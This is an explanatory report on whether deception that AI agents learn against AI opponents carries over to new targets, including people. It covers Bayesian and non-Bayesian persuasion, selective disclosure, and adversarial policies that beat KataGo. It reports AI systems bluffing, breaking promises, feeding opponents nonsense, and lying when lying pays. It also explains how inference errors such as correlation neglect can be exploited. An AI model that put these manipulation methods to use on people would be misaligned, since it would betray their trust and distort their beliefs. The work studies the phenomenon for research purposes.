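# Deception learned against AI opponents: exploits of one opponent or a general skill at manipulating beliefs

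## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers often train AI agents by having them compete with other AI agents. In games with hidden information, such as poker or the party game Werewolf, the agents sometimes learn to mislead their opponents by bluffing, feinting, accusing the innocent or withholding facts. They learn this without being programmed to do it, because it helps them win. What such an agent has learned is open to dispute. It may have found a flaw in the opponents it practised on, in which case the trick would fail on anyone else. Or it may have acquired a more general ability to make others believe false things, which would also work on other AI systems and on people.

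Two invented agents and a six-player hidden-role game illustrate the difference. Two players form the hidden side, and each knows the other is on it. The other four form the majority side and don't know which side anyone else is on. Each round, the players talk and then vote to expel someone. The majority side wins by expelling both hidden players, and the hidden side wins by surviving until it is no longer outnumbered.

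Both agents have practised on the hidden side against the same AI opponents, and each now wins 75 games in 100. When the "phrase agent" is suspected, it gives a stock reply that means nothing, such as "the quiet lamp has counted already". The reply disrupts something in the opponents' network, and they vote for someone else. The "accusing agent" picks a player whom nobody can vouch for and asks why that player has said so little, as a good human player might.

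Scores don't distinguish these two tactics. The difference should show quickly if people fill the four opposing seats. They would find the odd sentence strange and might well vote out the player who said it. The accusation is more likely to work, because people can't clear the accused player either, though after a few games they might notice which player the agent always accuses.

A tactic can look general to a human reader but depend on one opponent for its success. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model similar to the accusing agent. It came to favour accusations that the game record could not refute, but the extra wins it had gained when playing the hidden side disappeared against an AI opponent it had never met.

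### How training produces a trick

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. The agent plays and receives a reward, often just 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and an algorithm adjusts the values so that the agent's actions in winning games become more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. The agent is rewarded for beating whichever opponents it plays, whether or not it deceives them and whether or not they are people.

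It matters a good deal who the opponent is. A frozen opponent's policy does not change while the agent learns. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent itself, so a trick that relies on a blind spot may stop working once the copies lose the blind spot. Researchers use a held-out opponent only for testing, so the agent never meets it in training.

Training against a frozen opponent pushes a policy towards the best response, which is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response is to play paper every time, which on average wins 40 games in 100, loses 30 and ties the rest. But always playing paper loses every game to an opponent who plays only scissors. If both players instead choose each move a third of the time, they are at an equilibrium,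 meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own policy. A player who uses this even mixture breaks even on average against any opponent, including those with habits it could have exploited.

A simple ratio expresses how much of what an agent learned survives a change of opponent:

retained gain = improvement against the held-out opponent ÷ improvement against the training opponent

Suppose both invented agents won 50 of 100 games before training and 75 after. If the phrase agent then wins 51 against a held-out opponent and the accusing agent wins 70, their retained gains are 1/25, or 0.04, and 20/25, or 0.8.

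### What counts as deceiving a target

We normally explain human deception by what the deceiver knows and wants. Whether AI systems know or want anything is controversial, and researchers have mostly avoided the question. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, borrow from the study of animal behaviour, which faces the same difficulty. On their account, deception occurs when a receiver takes a signal to mean something untrue and acts on it, and the sender benefits. A harmless fly with a wasp's stripes deceives a bird in this sense. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, likewise require only that an AI systematically cause false beliefs while pursuing some outcome other than truth. This report uses the word "deception" in that sense, to mean causing false beliefs to one's own advantage, and makes no claim about conscious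 intent.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, accepts the broad definition for sorting risks but thinks it too coarse to explain why a system behaves as it does. Shkolnikov's example is a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and keep quiet. This output looks deceitful, but nothing selected it for its effect on anyone. For agents trained on wins, part of the explanation is already known, because the behaviour survived training by helping them win. The broad definition still leaves open how it helped, which is where the phrase agent and the accusing agent differ.

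One way to find out is to vary whether a model could benefit from misleading another player. Taylor and Bergen had language models send the other player a message about their own move in a simple two-choice game. In one version, the other player had already chosen, so a false message could achieve nothing. The models generally misreported their moves more often when doing so could help them.

The other half of the definition is the target's belief. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) points out that studying deception requires some model of what the opponent believes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts a workable criterion from Ward and colleagues, under which a target believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would act differently had it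 observed the statement to be false. An experimenter can check this by changing what the target sees.

By this criterion, the phrase agent deceives its opponents if its odd sentence makes them treat it as innocent, so that they defend it and draw conclusions from its innocence. They would then hold a false belief, however strangely they came by it. If the sentence only disrupts their votes without giving them a new belief, the agent has not deceived them.

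Two methods of producing false beliefs come up repeatedly. False signalling means sending a message or taking an action that points to something untrue, such as betting heavily on a weak poker hand or moving troops towards a place the player does not plan to attack. Selective disclosure means revealing true facts that help one's case and withholding those that hurt it. The accusing agent does this when it mentions a player's silence but withholds its own knowledge that the player is innocent. Deception can rely largely on true statements. Starace and colleagues describe a game character, built in earlier work by two of them, whose deceptions consisted of misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of cases. Its targets were other language models, so we can infer little from the figure about how people would have fared.

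An agent's ability to deceive is also separate from its inclination to do so, since a skilled agent may seldom deceive and an unskilled one may do it constantly. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured inclination, and found that frontier models behaved deceptively in a purpose-built game at an average rate of 73%, with individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. The dispute over whether learned deception carries over to new opponents is about ability.

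### Three positions on what the agents have learned

The broadest view is that competition teaches a general belief-manipulation skill, the ability to shift the beliefs of varied targets by controlling what they observe or are told. Park and colleagues count more than a dozen AI systems that have learned to deceive, and their leading examples play games. Playing against humans, Pluribus bluffed professional poker players into folding, AlphaStar feinted in the video game StarCraft II, and Cicero, which Meta built for the alliance game Diplomacy, promised to defend England after arranging with Germany to attack it.

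The best argument for this view is that the opportunity to deceive comes from the situation, since any person or program that must infer hidden facts from what others say and do can be misled. Park and colleagues add that language models can reason their way to deception as a means to a goal, which would not tie it to any one victim. In *Byte-size lies*, a Scimex press release, Park goes further and warns that cheating at games can lead to "breakthroughs in deceptive AI capabilities". *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, calling deception a "meta-skill" that does not depend on context.

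Some of the examples are less relevant than others to training against AI. Cicero, for instance, learned its dialogue from records of human games. A list of successes also cannot show that the same skill produced each one.

The opposite view is that the agents learn opponent-specific exploits, meaning behaviour that succeeds because of a habit or flaw of one opponent or a narrow class of opponents. If a nonsense phrase wins, the reward gives the agent no incentive to find anything better, and a neural network has plenty of odd reactions to exploit. He and colleagues raise this worry, and interpret their hidden-side result as a sign that the deception had adapted to the training opponent.

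Starace and colleagues reach a related doubt through risk assessment. They graded eight pieces of deception research and asked whether each mechanism could work in the ordinary settings where harm would occur, a property called ecological validity. They rated ecological validity near zero for an agent by Aitchison and colleagues that plays hidden-role games. The agent calculates how each available action would shift the other players' estimates of its role, then weighs concealment against progress in the game. It needs a fixed set of players, a list of visible actions, and opponents who revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. (Bayes' rule also limits how a sender can influence a target that applies it correctly and knows how the sender behaves.) Starace and colleagues judged Solly, which learned Liar's Poker through self-play, in much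 the same way, because it misleads by making bids that exist only within the game.

Starace and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to all game-trained deceivers. They hold that Cicero and a language model trained for Werewolf are limited to their games, but that the methods used to build them would transfer to ordinary text conversation. They based these judgements on the agents' designs and did not test any of the agents in a new setting.

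A third possibility is that training may find a shared weakness, an error of inference that both AI targets and people make but some other targets would not. There is reason to expect some overlap, because language models learn from human writing. Park and colleagues cite evidence that these models repeat common human misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis. An agent that practised on such a model could therefore discover an error that people make without ever interacting with a person.

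Much simpler programs can have recognisably human habits as well. Ahmadi and colleagues study opponents that respond only to how often a player has made each move in the past. In one of their games, both players choose *a* or *b* at the same time. The opponent wins a point from the deceiver if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and it may also sit out for a tiny sure gain. The opponent always picks whatever would have scored best against the deceiver's record so far. Now let the deceiver play *b, a, b, a* and so on:

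- In round 1 the opponent has no record to go on and plays *a* by default. The deceiver plays *b* and gains a point.
- In round 2 the record shows one *b*, so the opponent plays *b*. The deceiver plays *a* and gains another.
- In round 3 the record is even, so the opponent sits out and nobody gains much.
- In round 4 the record leans towards *b* again, the opponent follows it, and the deceiver switches to *a*.

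From there the deceiver gains a point every second round for as long as the game lasts. If it instead announced a fixed mixture of moves and stuck to it, it would gain roughly nothing at best. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the deceiver to a pool shark, who loses on purpose until somebody bets money. People do fall for pool sharks, but an opponent that tracked the order of the moves would notice the alternation almost immediately and win every round. A skill that relies on opponents ignoring order could therefore work on a counting program and on some people, but fail against a target that doesn't ignore it. Success against people alone can't show whether the deceiver has a general skill or is exploiting a weakness that people share with the program. Testing this requires further targets, chosen because they make different mistakes.

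### New tasks are not new targets

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two ways a skill can carry over. An agent may face the same target in a new task, or a new target in the same task, and success in one case doesn't imply success in the other. The phrase agent might also win a different game with its sentence if its opponent is the same network, because the flaw is in the network. The accusing agent might beat people at the hidden-role game but be unable to bluff at poker.

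The "meta-skill" claim rests on the first kind of evidence. Ying and colleagues had language models compete for contracts, with each bidder's capabilities hidden from the client. After a session, a model rewrote its own instructions based on what had happened, sometimes with guidance towards deception or honesty. The researchers then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine new ones. Models that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22% of the time. Two of the models guided towards deception, Gemini and Qwen, won every time, while Qwen guided towards honesty won 67% of the time.

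With nine scenarios, the gap between Qwen's two results amounts to about three contracts, which is weak evidence for a general law about deception and honesty. The larger problem is that GPT-4o was the client throughout. The result shows that a way of writing bids that worked on GPT-4o for one contract also worked on it for others. Ying and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with human annotations, but they made this comparison to check their automated measurements and did not test the bids on human clients.

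Solly is the reverse case. It learned by playing itself and then held its own against elite human players, so its bluffing transferred readily to new opponents. Starace and colleagues know this and still rate its ecological validity as negligible, because they are asking about settings outside the game. People can therefore correctly cite Solly as proof both that deception learned against AI works on humans and that such deception does not extend beyond the game in which it was learned.

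## What a target that holds beliefs can be made to believe

How far a deceiver can move a new target depends on how that target turns evidence into belief. Economists have long studied the question with imaginary targets whose reasoning follows an equation, and the usual equation is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the six-player game, a majority player faces five others, two of them hidden, so the odds that a given one of them is hidden start at 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. If hidden players dodge questions twice as often as the rest, the likelihood ratio of a dodge is 2, so one dodge doubles the odds to 4 to 3, a probability of 57%.

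A Bayesian target is hard to fool both because it does the arithmetic correctly and because it knows how the sender behaves, which gives it the right likelihood ratio to put into the formula. A Bayesian player who knew that only the phrase agent talks about quiet lamps would take the sentence as proof that the speaker was the phrase agent.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) found in *Bayesian Persuasion* that it is possible to manipulate a target like this, but only within a strict limit. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and convicts if it reaches 0.5. Of 1,000 such defendants, 300 would be guilty.

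If the prosecutor can only make claims that nobody can check, the judge never convicts. A prosecutor who gained by saying "guilty" would say it about every defendant, so the word carries no information and the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. If the prosecutor instead reveals the whole truth each time, the judge convicts the 300 guilty defendants, or 30% of the total.

The prosecutor can double that figure by designing the investigation. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor decides in advance whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly. Under the best design, the report is "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 1,000 reports, 600 are "guilty", and 300 of those are correct. A judge who sees a "guilty" report puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The other 400 reports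 are "innocent", all correctly. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

No design can do better, because a Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average to the belief held before. Here the judge ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the starting belief. If the judge reached 0.5 in more than 60% of cases, the average would exceed 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit, so some investigation can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the starting belief.

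The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when the belief reaches 0.5. Lowering the belief from 0.3 to 0 in some cases doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, and it allows the belief to rise to 0.5 in other cases. On a graph, the prosecutor's payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A straight line from the payoff at belief 0 to the payoff at belief 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at belief 0.3, and that height is the conviction rate. In general, a sender can gain from persuasion whenever such a line passes above the payoff from leaving the target alone.

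A judge who believed every report would convict all 1,000 defendants. The prosecutor can get a conviction rate above 60% only from a judge who makes mistakes.

It is debatable whether the prosecutor has deceived the Bayesian judge at all. The judge convicts 300 innocent people, but accurately believes that each of the 600 convicted defendants is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The reports even move the judge's beliefs towards the truth on average. For guilty defendants, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and for innocent ones it falls to an average of about 0.21 (3/7 of them get 0.5 and the rest get 0). This doesn't depend on these particular numbers, because under Bayes' rule a report can raise the belief in guilt only if guilty defendants are more likely to get it than innocent ones. A sender can lead a Bayesian to wrong conclusions in individual cases, as a good bluffer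 does in poker, but can't make a Bayesian's beliefs worse on average.

The rules forbid the prosecutor from hiding or altering the result, and this commitment is an advantage that a player in a talking game usually lacks. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that removing the commitment never helps the sender, so their figure is an upper bound for every other form of communication with a Bayesian target. An agent in a hidden-role game may do much worse, but it can't exceed this bound unless its listeners err.

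The optimal investigation is also fragile. It raises the judge's belief in guilt just enough to leave the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. A judge who required a probability of 0.51 would never convict. If the prosecutor had reported only 40% of innocent defendants as guilty, the conviction rate would have been two points lower, at 58%, but a guilty report would have raised the judge's belief to about 0.52, enough to persuade a slightly tougher judge. A process that rewards only convictions by the original judge would not favor this safer investigation.

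### Judges who misread the evidence

People often depart from Bayes' rule, and de Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out what a sender should do about it. Much of their analysis covers targets whose belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The most common model of this kind comes from the economist David Grether and adds two exponents to Bayes' rule:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

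When both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, the target neglects the base rate, giving too little weight to how common guilt was. If β is above 1, the target over-infers, reading too much into the evidence, and if β is below 1, it under-infers.

The conviction rates that follow for non-Bayesian judges are this report's own calculations from Grether's formula, using the original prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5. The investigations all report every guilty defendant as guilty and differ only in how many innocent defendants they also report as guilty. For a judge with α = 1, the largest share of innocent defendants that the prosecutor can report as guilty and still get convictions is (3/7) raised to the power 1/β. This share is about 65% with β = 2 and about 18% with β = 0.5.

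| Investigation designed for | Innocent defendants reported guilty | Convictions, over-inferring judge (β = 2) | Convictions, Bayesian judge | Convictions, under-inferring judge (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-inferring judge | 65% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian judge | 43% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Under-inferring judge | 18% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Full disclosure | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The investigation with the highest conviction rate in the table transfers worst. The judge it was designed for convicts 76% of defendants, and the other two judges convict none. A Bayesian judge acquits after seeing its "guilty" report because only about 40% of defendants who receive that report are guilty. The investigation designed for the Bayesian judge has a retained gain of 1 if the new judge over-infers and 0 if the new judge under-infers, so a test on only one new target could support either side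 of the dispute.

Both non-Bayesian judges end up with beliefs that are wrong on average. Under the investigation designed for the under-inferring judge, a "guilty" report is correct 70% of the time, but the judge treats it as correct only 50% of the time. That judge's average belief in guilt is about 0.21, when the true rate is 0.30. Even so, the reports move the under-inferring judge towards the truth, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The investigation designed for the over-inferring judge moves that judge away from the truth when the defendant is innocent, raising the average belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.33, which can't happen to a Bayesian.

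Now suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to face any of the three judges and can't tell which. The best single investigation is the cautious one, which wins a conviction 43% of the time with every judge. The one designed for the Bayesian judge averages 40%, and the most aggressive averages 25%. A prosecutor who could identify the judge before choosing an investigation would average about 60%. Being effective against varied targets can therefore come from a cautious method that happens to work on all of them or from the ability to work out which one is present. That ability is more valuable, and closer to what people usually mean by skill at manipulation.

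The prosecutor also needs to know the target in other versions of the example. Robertson makes the judge loss-averse and finds that a prosecutor who underestimates that aversion can't persuade the judge at all.

Different mistakes can leave a target open to the same trick. At a threshold of 0.5, only the ratio of α to β matters, so a judge who weighs evidence correctly but neglects the base rate (α = 0.5, β = 1) convicts on exactly the same reports as the over-inferring judge in the table. At a threshold of 0.9, the investigation that works best on the over-inferring judge gets 45% of defendants convicted, but the judge who neglects the base rate reaches a belief of only 0.75 from the same reports and acquits everyone. An experimenter who saw the same trick work on an AI target and on a person could easily conclude that they share a weakness, even though a change to the task would have revealed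 the difference.

Repetition is a simple way to produce over-inference. De Clippel and Zhang discuss targets with correlation neglect, who treat copies of one piece of evidence as independent. For them, hearing the same report K times has the same effect as setting β to K. Two witnesses who repeat the same report therefore turn an otherwise competent judge into the β = 2 judge of the table. If the judge hears the report five times, the prosecutor could convict 89%, and if ten times, 94%. The two hidden players in the six-player game can do the same by both making the same accusation, if the others treat them as independent observers.

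Timing can also matter. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) compares giving a target all the evidence at once with giving it in two steps. The timing makes no difference under some updating rules. Under Grether's rule, gradual disclosure can help or hurt the sender, partly because a base-rate neglecter discounts its earlier belief every time it updates. With α = 0.5, a report containing no information moves the judge's belief from 0.30 to 0.40, and a second one moves it to 0.45. A sender could therefore reduce such a target's initial confidence by sending repeated reports that contain no evidence.

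De Clippel and Zhang point out that a sender does worst against a stubborn target who never changes its mind and best against a totally gullible one. Between these extremes, they find that for a broad class of updating rules, including Bayes' rule, no rule makes a target easier to persuade than another rule does in every possible problem. Irrational targets are therefore not always easier to fool than rational ones. Rankings do exist within narrower classes of problem, as the table shows for a sender who only ever wants convictions. But a researcher couldn't measure how gullible a target is in one game and assume the result holds in all the others.

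### What silence should tell a target

So far the sender has been designing reports. In many games the sender instead holds facts that others could check, and chooses which to show. Frechette (2017) describes an experiment that puts these situations on a single scale. A sender learns the colour of a ball and sends a message to a receiver, who must guess it. The experimenters vary whether the sender can lie about the colour or only withhold it, and how likely a plan announced in advance is to bind the sender. When the sender can lie freely, the game is ordinary talk if no plan is binding and the prosecutor's problem if the plan is fully binding. When the sender can't lie but can stay silent, and no plan is binding, it is a disclosure game.

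Selective disclosure should fail in such a game if the target reasons well. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman both published this argument in 1981. For example, a player might draw a card numbered 1 to 5 and want an opponent to guess as high a number as possible. The player may show the card or leave it face down.

- If the opponent guesses 3, the average, for any face-down card, players holding a 4 or 5 will show it.
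- A face-down card must then be a 1, 2 or 3, so a sensible opponent guesses 2.
- Now a player holding a 3 does better by showing it, and the sensible guess falls to 1.5.
- A player holding a 2 then shows it too, and a face-down card can only be a 1.

Silence ends up meaning the worst possible news. The average card is 3, but an opponent who stops at the first step and keeps guessing 3 when the player stays silent will guess 3.6 on average across all cards. The player has created a systematic false belief without making a false statement.

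Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. Even if everything on the chart is correct, a careful buyer would ask why the salesman chose to compare lifetime costs and what a chart of repair rates would have shown.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game and found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many human receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders predicted this fairly accurately, and the more they expected it, the more they withheld. The error appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. This matters for transfer, because an agent that discloses selectively might do well against strangers but much worse against people who learn after each round what it was hiding.

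The argument from silence also weakens when a player might have nothing to show. Suppose that half the time the card is locked and can't be turned over, and the opponent can't tell when. The sensible guess for a face-down card is then about 2.6, and players holding a 1 or 2 do gain by hiding it. This is closer to a hidden-role game, where most players are silent because they know nothing. That helps the accusing agent, because when it doesn't clear a player, nobody can tell whether it could have. A Bayesian opponent would still be right on average, since the guess of 2.6 allows for the players who are hiding something.

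### Why lies work at all

If careful targets discount what senders tell them, the success of ordinary lying needs an explanation. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts with the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary, which suggested an attack on Calais. The Germans defended Calais too heavily, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

Standard game theory has trouble explaining this kind of deception. Each side wants the other to fail, and a fake army costs little to build. If the Germans could learn anything useful from it, the Allies would do better to send a different message, so at equilibrium the Germans learn nothing from the fake army and ignore it. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) notes that equilibrium makes such communication irrelevant, although deception is common and often succeeds.

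Crawford solves this by letting some players reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest receiver takes a message at face value. A cleverer one expects a lie and does the opposite, and the next expects the sender to have anticipated that. Crawford mixes these players with fully sophisticated ones, who know how common each type is. When sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, messages have no effect on the outcome. When they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses whichever message fools the most common type of simple receiver.

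Which message misleads a target depends on the population of opponents. Crawford borrows an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lies in ambush along one of two roads and lights campfires there. The fleeing Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick to keep him off an undefended road, so he goes towards them and walks into the ambush. Someone who took the fires at face value would have chosen the other road. An agent trained against opponents like Cao Cao would learn to tell the truth about its ambushes, and would do badly against anyone who believed it.

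People seem to trust messages somewhat even when they have reason to ignore them. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5, sent a message about it, and earned more if the receiver chose a number higher than the truth. When the players' interests were furthest apart, the only equilibrium had the receiver ignore the message and choose 3. Senders exaggerated, but their messages were still more truthful than in the equilibrium, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have. A model with a mix of players who reason one, two or three steps ahead fitted both patterns.

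A target can also fail by reasoning correctly from an inaccurate idea of the sender. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) describes targets who know how a player behaves on average but not how that behaviour changes with the situation. Suppose someone tells the truth on nineteen trivial matters and lies on the twentieth, which decides the game. Such a target correctly estimates that this person is honest 95% of the time, but wrongly applies that figure to the twentieth statement.

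A receiver can be unsure about a sender without holding a false belief. Crawford mentions an older model by Joel Sobel in which a receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Friends always tell the truth, and enemies do too until a lie becomes valuable enough. An enemy's eventual lie can fool even a Bayesian receiver. But if the receiver correctly estimates how many senders are enemies, its trust is justified on average, because what it gains by believing friends makes up for what it loses to the enemy it didn't catch. Enemies can profit systematically only if the receiver underestimates how common they are or misjudges how they behave.

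When a sender trains against a frozen opponent, the opponent's beliefs about the sender can become wrong even if they were correct at the start. For example, a Bayesian judge may have learned, before being frozen, that a "guilty" report means a 0.5 probability of guilt. The prosecutor can then report everyone as guilty and get a 100% conviction rate, because the judge still reads the report the same way. The judge's only failing is that its information about the prosecutor is out of date. People who meet an agent for the first time may have the same problem, so the trick could work on them too, at least at first. It should stop working once they see how often the agent's reports are false.

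Deception can reliably worsen a target's beliefs only if the target misreads evidence or misjudges the sender. An agent that learns to deceive this way has therefore learned to exploit at least one such error, even if its methods, such as accusation or selective disclosure, look general. Whether those methods work on people depends on whether people make the same error.

### Errors that people and AI targets make

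People's bias in weighing evidence varies, so an agent could not learn it as one fixed bias. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people in inference experiments mostly react too little to evidence, whereas forecasters in surveys about the economy and financial markets mostly react too much. The strength of the evidence explains part of the variation. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. In Grether's terms, the same person has a β above 1 for weak evidence and below 1 for strong evidence. A deceiver would often do better giving such a person several weak hints than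 one strong one, but an agent that had practised on a target with a constant β would have had no reason to discover this.

The evidence suggests that language models respond differently. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models act as the court in trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models saw the evidence in three instalments, with either the most damaging or the most favourable items first. Without instructions on how to reason, they behaved roughly like Bayesians. Stronger evidence changed their beliefs more, and the order of the evidence had only a limited effect on their final beliefs. The larger models' stated beliefs agreed moderately well with calculated Bayesian ones, while the smaller models' beliefs were noisier.

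"Moderately" leaves room for plenty of exploitable error, and the benchmark was also approximate, because it relied on another model's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence. Cheng and colleagues also warn that language models' capacity for rational inference can make their default behaviour systematically unlike people's. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) nevertheless uses language models as approximately Bayesian stand-ins for human listeners. That is reasonable for studying what a sender can do to a competent target, but it may leave out the mistakes that make people easy or hard to deceive.

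Large models could also imitate other kinds of judge, including Grether's, when Cheng and colleagues gave them the equations for those judges. Researchers can therefore train a sender against a deliberately varied set of targets. Small models trained this way changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian judges.

The direction of any mismatch matters as much as its size. In the prosecutor example, a sender that practised on a judge who was harder to convince than people would win convictions at the same rate with people, though it would miss some it could have won. A sender that practised on an easier judge could lose every conviction. Near-Bayesian language models could be harder or easier to convince than people, depending on the evidence. People tend to over-infer from weak hints, so the model is harder to convince there, and what works on it should work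 on them. Where people under-infer from strong evidence, the model is easier to convince, and a report that barely convinces it may not convince a person.

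## How training produces deception that works on only one opponent

For the agent, a frozen opponent is effectively part of the surroundings, like a slippery patch of floor. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, put this formally. What happens next in a two-player game depends on the current state and on both players' actions. With a fixed opponent, we can average over its actions:

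P(next state | state, agent's action) = sum over the opponent's actions of P(opponent's action | state) × P(next state | state, both actions)

The left-hand side no longer includes the opponent's action, so the agent faces an ordinary single-player problem in which the opponent's beliefs have no special role.

Suppose an agent on the hidden side of the six-player game can answer suspicion in three ways. At first it makes a plain denial 90% of the time, accuses somebody else 9% of the time and says the sentence about the quiet lamp 1% of the time. Against its frozen opponents, these replies win 50%, 70% and 80% of games. In a simple form of training, the agent imitates its own winning games, so that after each round:

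new share of a reply = old share × its win rate ÷ overall win rate

After 10 rounds, accusations make up 57% of the agent's replies and the nonsense 24%. The nonsense overtakes the accusations after 17 rounds and makes up 86% of replies after 30. Accusations spread first because the agent already made them fairly often, and the nonsense replaces them because it wins more often. The reward doesn't depend on why the agent won, so the agent earns as much for making its opponent malfunction as for giving it a false belief.

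How often the agent says each sentence before training also matters, because training can't reinforce a sentence the agent never says. A language model starts with human habits of speech and will try accusations long before nonsense, whereas a network that starts with random values has no such preference. Even so, the plausible accusations that He and colleagues' model learned also failed on a new opponent.

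### Attackers trained on frozen victims

The strangest exploits come from experiments whose attackers started with random parameters. Gleave and colleagues took simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained through self-play and fixed their policies so that they stopped learning. They then trained new opponents against these victims for less than 3% as long as the victims had trained. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The new attacker won 86% without ever standing up or touching the runner. It moved about on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over.

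Odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games. Training must have found particular movements that the runner's network handled badly. To check that the attacker won because of what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. Having less information made the runner far better against the attacker, which would not happen with a Bayesian target.

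In a sumo game, where a wrestler loses by falling over, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Two other victims were trained the same way and differed from the first only in their random starting points. Yet the tactic won only 62% and 45% of games against them, less than ordinary wrestlers won.

The robots were clumsy by human standards, which might have explained their weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their first attacker exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends games. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker arranged the board so that KataGo passed while it was losing. This strategy won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and finding it took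 the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker. Training took about 2,223 processor-days, over a hundred times as many as before, and the attacker learned to exploit a subtler flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

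Neither attacker plays Go well. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the passing attacker easily and the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Over a month on a public Go server, the ring attacker played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It chose its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply, which put it at some disadvantage there, but Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped much.

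With no further training, the ring attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and 5 of 142 against a third, ELF OpenGo. A beginner would win practically none, so the retained gains are about 0.06 and 0.04. The flaw is more widespread than these figures suggest. A Go expert on the team learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. The expert even beat a KataGo bot that started with a nine-stone advantage. Other people have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

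Many Go programs shared the weakness, and the attacker had only tuned its way of exploiting it to one of them. A low retained gain can therefore mean either that a new opponent lacks the flaw or that it has the flaw but the agent exploits it poorly. People seem to lack this flaw. The team's expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have saved the ring.

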